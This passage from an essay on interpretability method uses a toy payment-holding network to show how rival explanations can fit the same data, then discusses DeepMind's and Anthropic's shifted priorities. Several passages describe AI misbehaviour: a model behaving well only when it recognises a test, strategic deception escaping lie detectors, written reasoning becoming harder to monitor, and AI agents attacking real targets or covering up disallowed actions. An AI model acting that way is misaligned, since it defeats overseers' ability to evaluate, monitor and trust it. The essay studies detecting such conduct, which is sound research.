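| Large, abroad | Yes | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Large, at home | No | Hold | Pass | Pass | Hold |
| Small, abroad | No | Pass | Hold | Pass | Hold |

If an explanation only has to predict and control the tested cases, all four are equally good. A pragmatist can reply that the bank should also test any other payments it needs predictions for. That is reasonable, but it helps only with conditions that someone thought of and was able to test. *The Dead Salmons* warns that explanations that fit equally well can differ arbitrarily on unseen data, and that researchers rarely check the assumptions they use to choose among them.

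A realist believes that only one of the four rules is true but still doesn't know which one. The realist and the pragmatist therefore both need to test the two missing kinds of payment.

Changing a network's activations could also give someone reliable control of a behaviour without showing how the network normally produces it. *The Dead Salmons* cites a 2023 finding by Makelov and colleagues that swapping part of an activation can change the output by activating an alternative pathway, although Wu and colleagues dispute that this makes the result an illusion.

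Some differences between explanations can't affect any prediction, such as whether the earlier compiled program marks each "x" or every letter that isn't an "x". If two descriptions agree on every input and every intervention, a realist may still think only one is correct, but nobody using the network needs to know which.

### When the difference affects a decision

The bank doesn't need to distinguish between the four rules if it only wants to switch off the holds during an emergency, or if it wants to estimate next month's reviews and expects the same kinds of payment.

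Which explanation is right matters when someone tries to fix a problem. Suppose customers complain that the network holds their payments to hotels abroad, and someone suggests splitting a £3,000 bill into six payments of £500. This works if the network holds all large payments, or only those that are both large and foreign. Under the other two rules, the bank would hold all six payments, and the customer would be worse off than before.

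The rules also make different predictions when conditions change. If the bank takes on customers who buy expensive furniture at home, two of the rules predict many more holds and two predict none. In a language model, the untested condition may be a rare combination of activations. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports Neel Nanda's worry that the neuron that seems to detect pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but an accurate description of each neuron on ordinary inputs could miss what the two do together.

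Attributing a motive is harder still. Sonnet 4.5's original test results could be explained by the model behaving well in general, or only when it recognised a test. Both explanations predicted 0% misbehaviour in tests the model recognised, but they predict different behaviour in ordinary use, which is what matters when deciding whether to release it.

The rise to 8% is evidence that recognising the test mattered. But subtracting a direction might also make a model behave worse by disrupting something else, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Researchers can test for them with a null model, by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size and checking whether the rate rises just as much. Google DeepMind also says that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. The two rates can't establish that, because recognising a test might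 make the model behave more as it did in training, without any aim of passing.

### What two laboratories now aim for

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It was disappointed by the progress so far, its own included, and lists several obstacles:

- sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still reconstruct activations with substantial error, which shows no sign of going away;
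- self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret;
- current models sample their text, use tools and work over many turns, so their algorithms are much more complicated.

The team now measures progress with "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for a problem it expects with future ones. It starts with simple methods such as prompting and probes, and tries complicated ones only if those fail. For one proxy task, the team predicted that a probe reading a few SAE latents would work better than other probes on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The result changed its view of SAEs, and it has since made research on them a lower priority, though it still considers them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

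The team's pragmatic approach still involves working with activations, comparing rival hypotheses and trying to falsify them, as the older programme did. The team treats full reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and judges it by its results on tasks. It also accepts that understanding a mechanism can be a proxy task if the researcher uses the explanation to predict the result of a new intervention. Such a prediction could distinguish between the four payment rules.

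Proxy tasks can have the same problem as the bank's sample. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. If every lie in the benchmark came with an admission, the detector would get a perfect score but miss strategic deception later. The team therefore recommends regularly looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the real goal.

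A reader's comment below *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a broader objection, that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have planned theirs around practical benefits. Another reader replies that most progress is incremental. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, objects that judging interpretability against simpler methods favours techniques that beat those methods on the metric, which may not be the techniques that produce understanding. Google DeepMind partly answers these objections by allowing curiosity-driven projects, but it limits their exploratory phase, ideally to two weeks, and wants a proxy task at the end. These requirements could rule out explanations that take years to become testable. But a researcher who pursues understanding without such a test may not notice that an explanation is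 wrong.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by splitting the model into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise, and is also looking for descriptions at different levels of abstraction, as a pluralist would recommend.

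One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or what in its context led to the decision.

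Investigations like these make it more important to tell certain explanations apart, even though the team has moved away from explaining the whole model. Suppose an agent attacks a real company during a security test. It might have mistaken the company for part of the exercise, or it might have known the company was out of bounds and attacked it anyway. Describing the exercise more clearly might prevent the mistake, but it wouldn't stop an agent that already knew the limits.

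### How to report the explanations that remain

A useful report starts by stating the question and the class of explanations the researcher searched. Readers need to know the class because a larger, more complex one is more likely to contain a false explanation that happens to fit, as *The Dead Salmons* points out. They also need to know which explanations the researcher never considered. This information would help regulators too, if a provider used a circuit to describe a model's general logic.

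A researcher should report all the surviving explanations or, if there are too many, what they have in common. They may share components, such as edges that appear in every accurate circuit. If a circuit needs unit A or unit B, but not both, then neither unit appears in every working circuit. The researcher can still report that every working circuit needs at least one of the two.

Researchers who are uncertain about a result should specify which rival explanations remain. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat its results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. That is a fair warning about how finished the work is, but it is too general for readers to learn from it which explanations are still possible.

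For the bank's network, a typical claim would be: "We found the unit that detects large payments." A better version would be:

> To find out which payments the network holds, we considered the 16 possible rules that use only whether a payment is large (over £1,000) and whether it is foreign (the shop is abroad). Four rules fit all 2,000 decisions in our sample: hold a payment if it is large, if it is foreign, if it is both, or if it is either. All four hold large foreign payments and pass small domestic ones. If our sample is random, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.85% of payments from the same source are of these two kinds and get the decision the rules predict. Setting one hidden unit to zero released every held payment, so these holds depend on that unit. Our data do not favour any of the four rules, but testing large domestic payments and small foreign ones would separate them.

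The figure of 99.85% comes from finding no exceptions in 2,000 payments. If 0.15% of payments were exceptions, a random sample of that size would miss them all only about 5% of the time. Another 2,000 payments like these would raise the figure to about 99.93% but would not eliminate any of the four rules.

If the network follows one of the 16 rules, one payment of each missing kind would be enough to identify which one. The researchers should still try several of each kind, because a real network might follow none of these rules. For example, it might hold a domestic payment of £5,000 and pass one of £1,200. They should also vary the currency. If every foreign payment in the sample was in euros or dollars, the unit might be responding to the currency rather than the shop's location. A payment in pounds to a shop abroad would distinguish the two.
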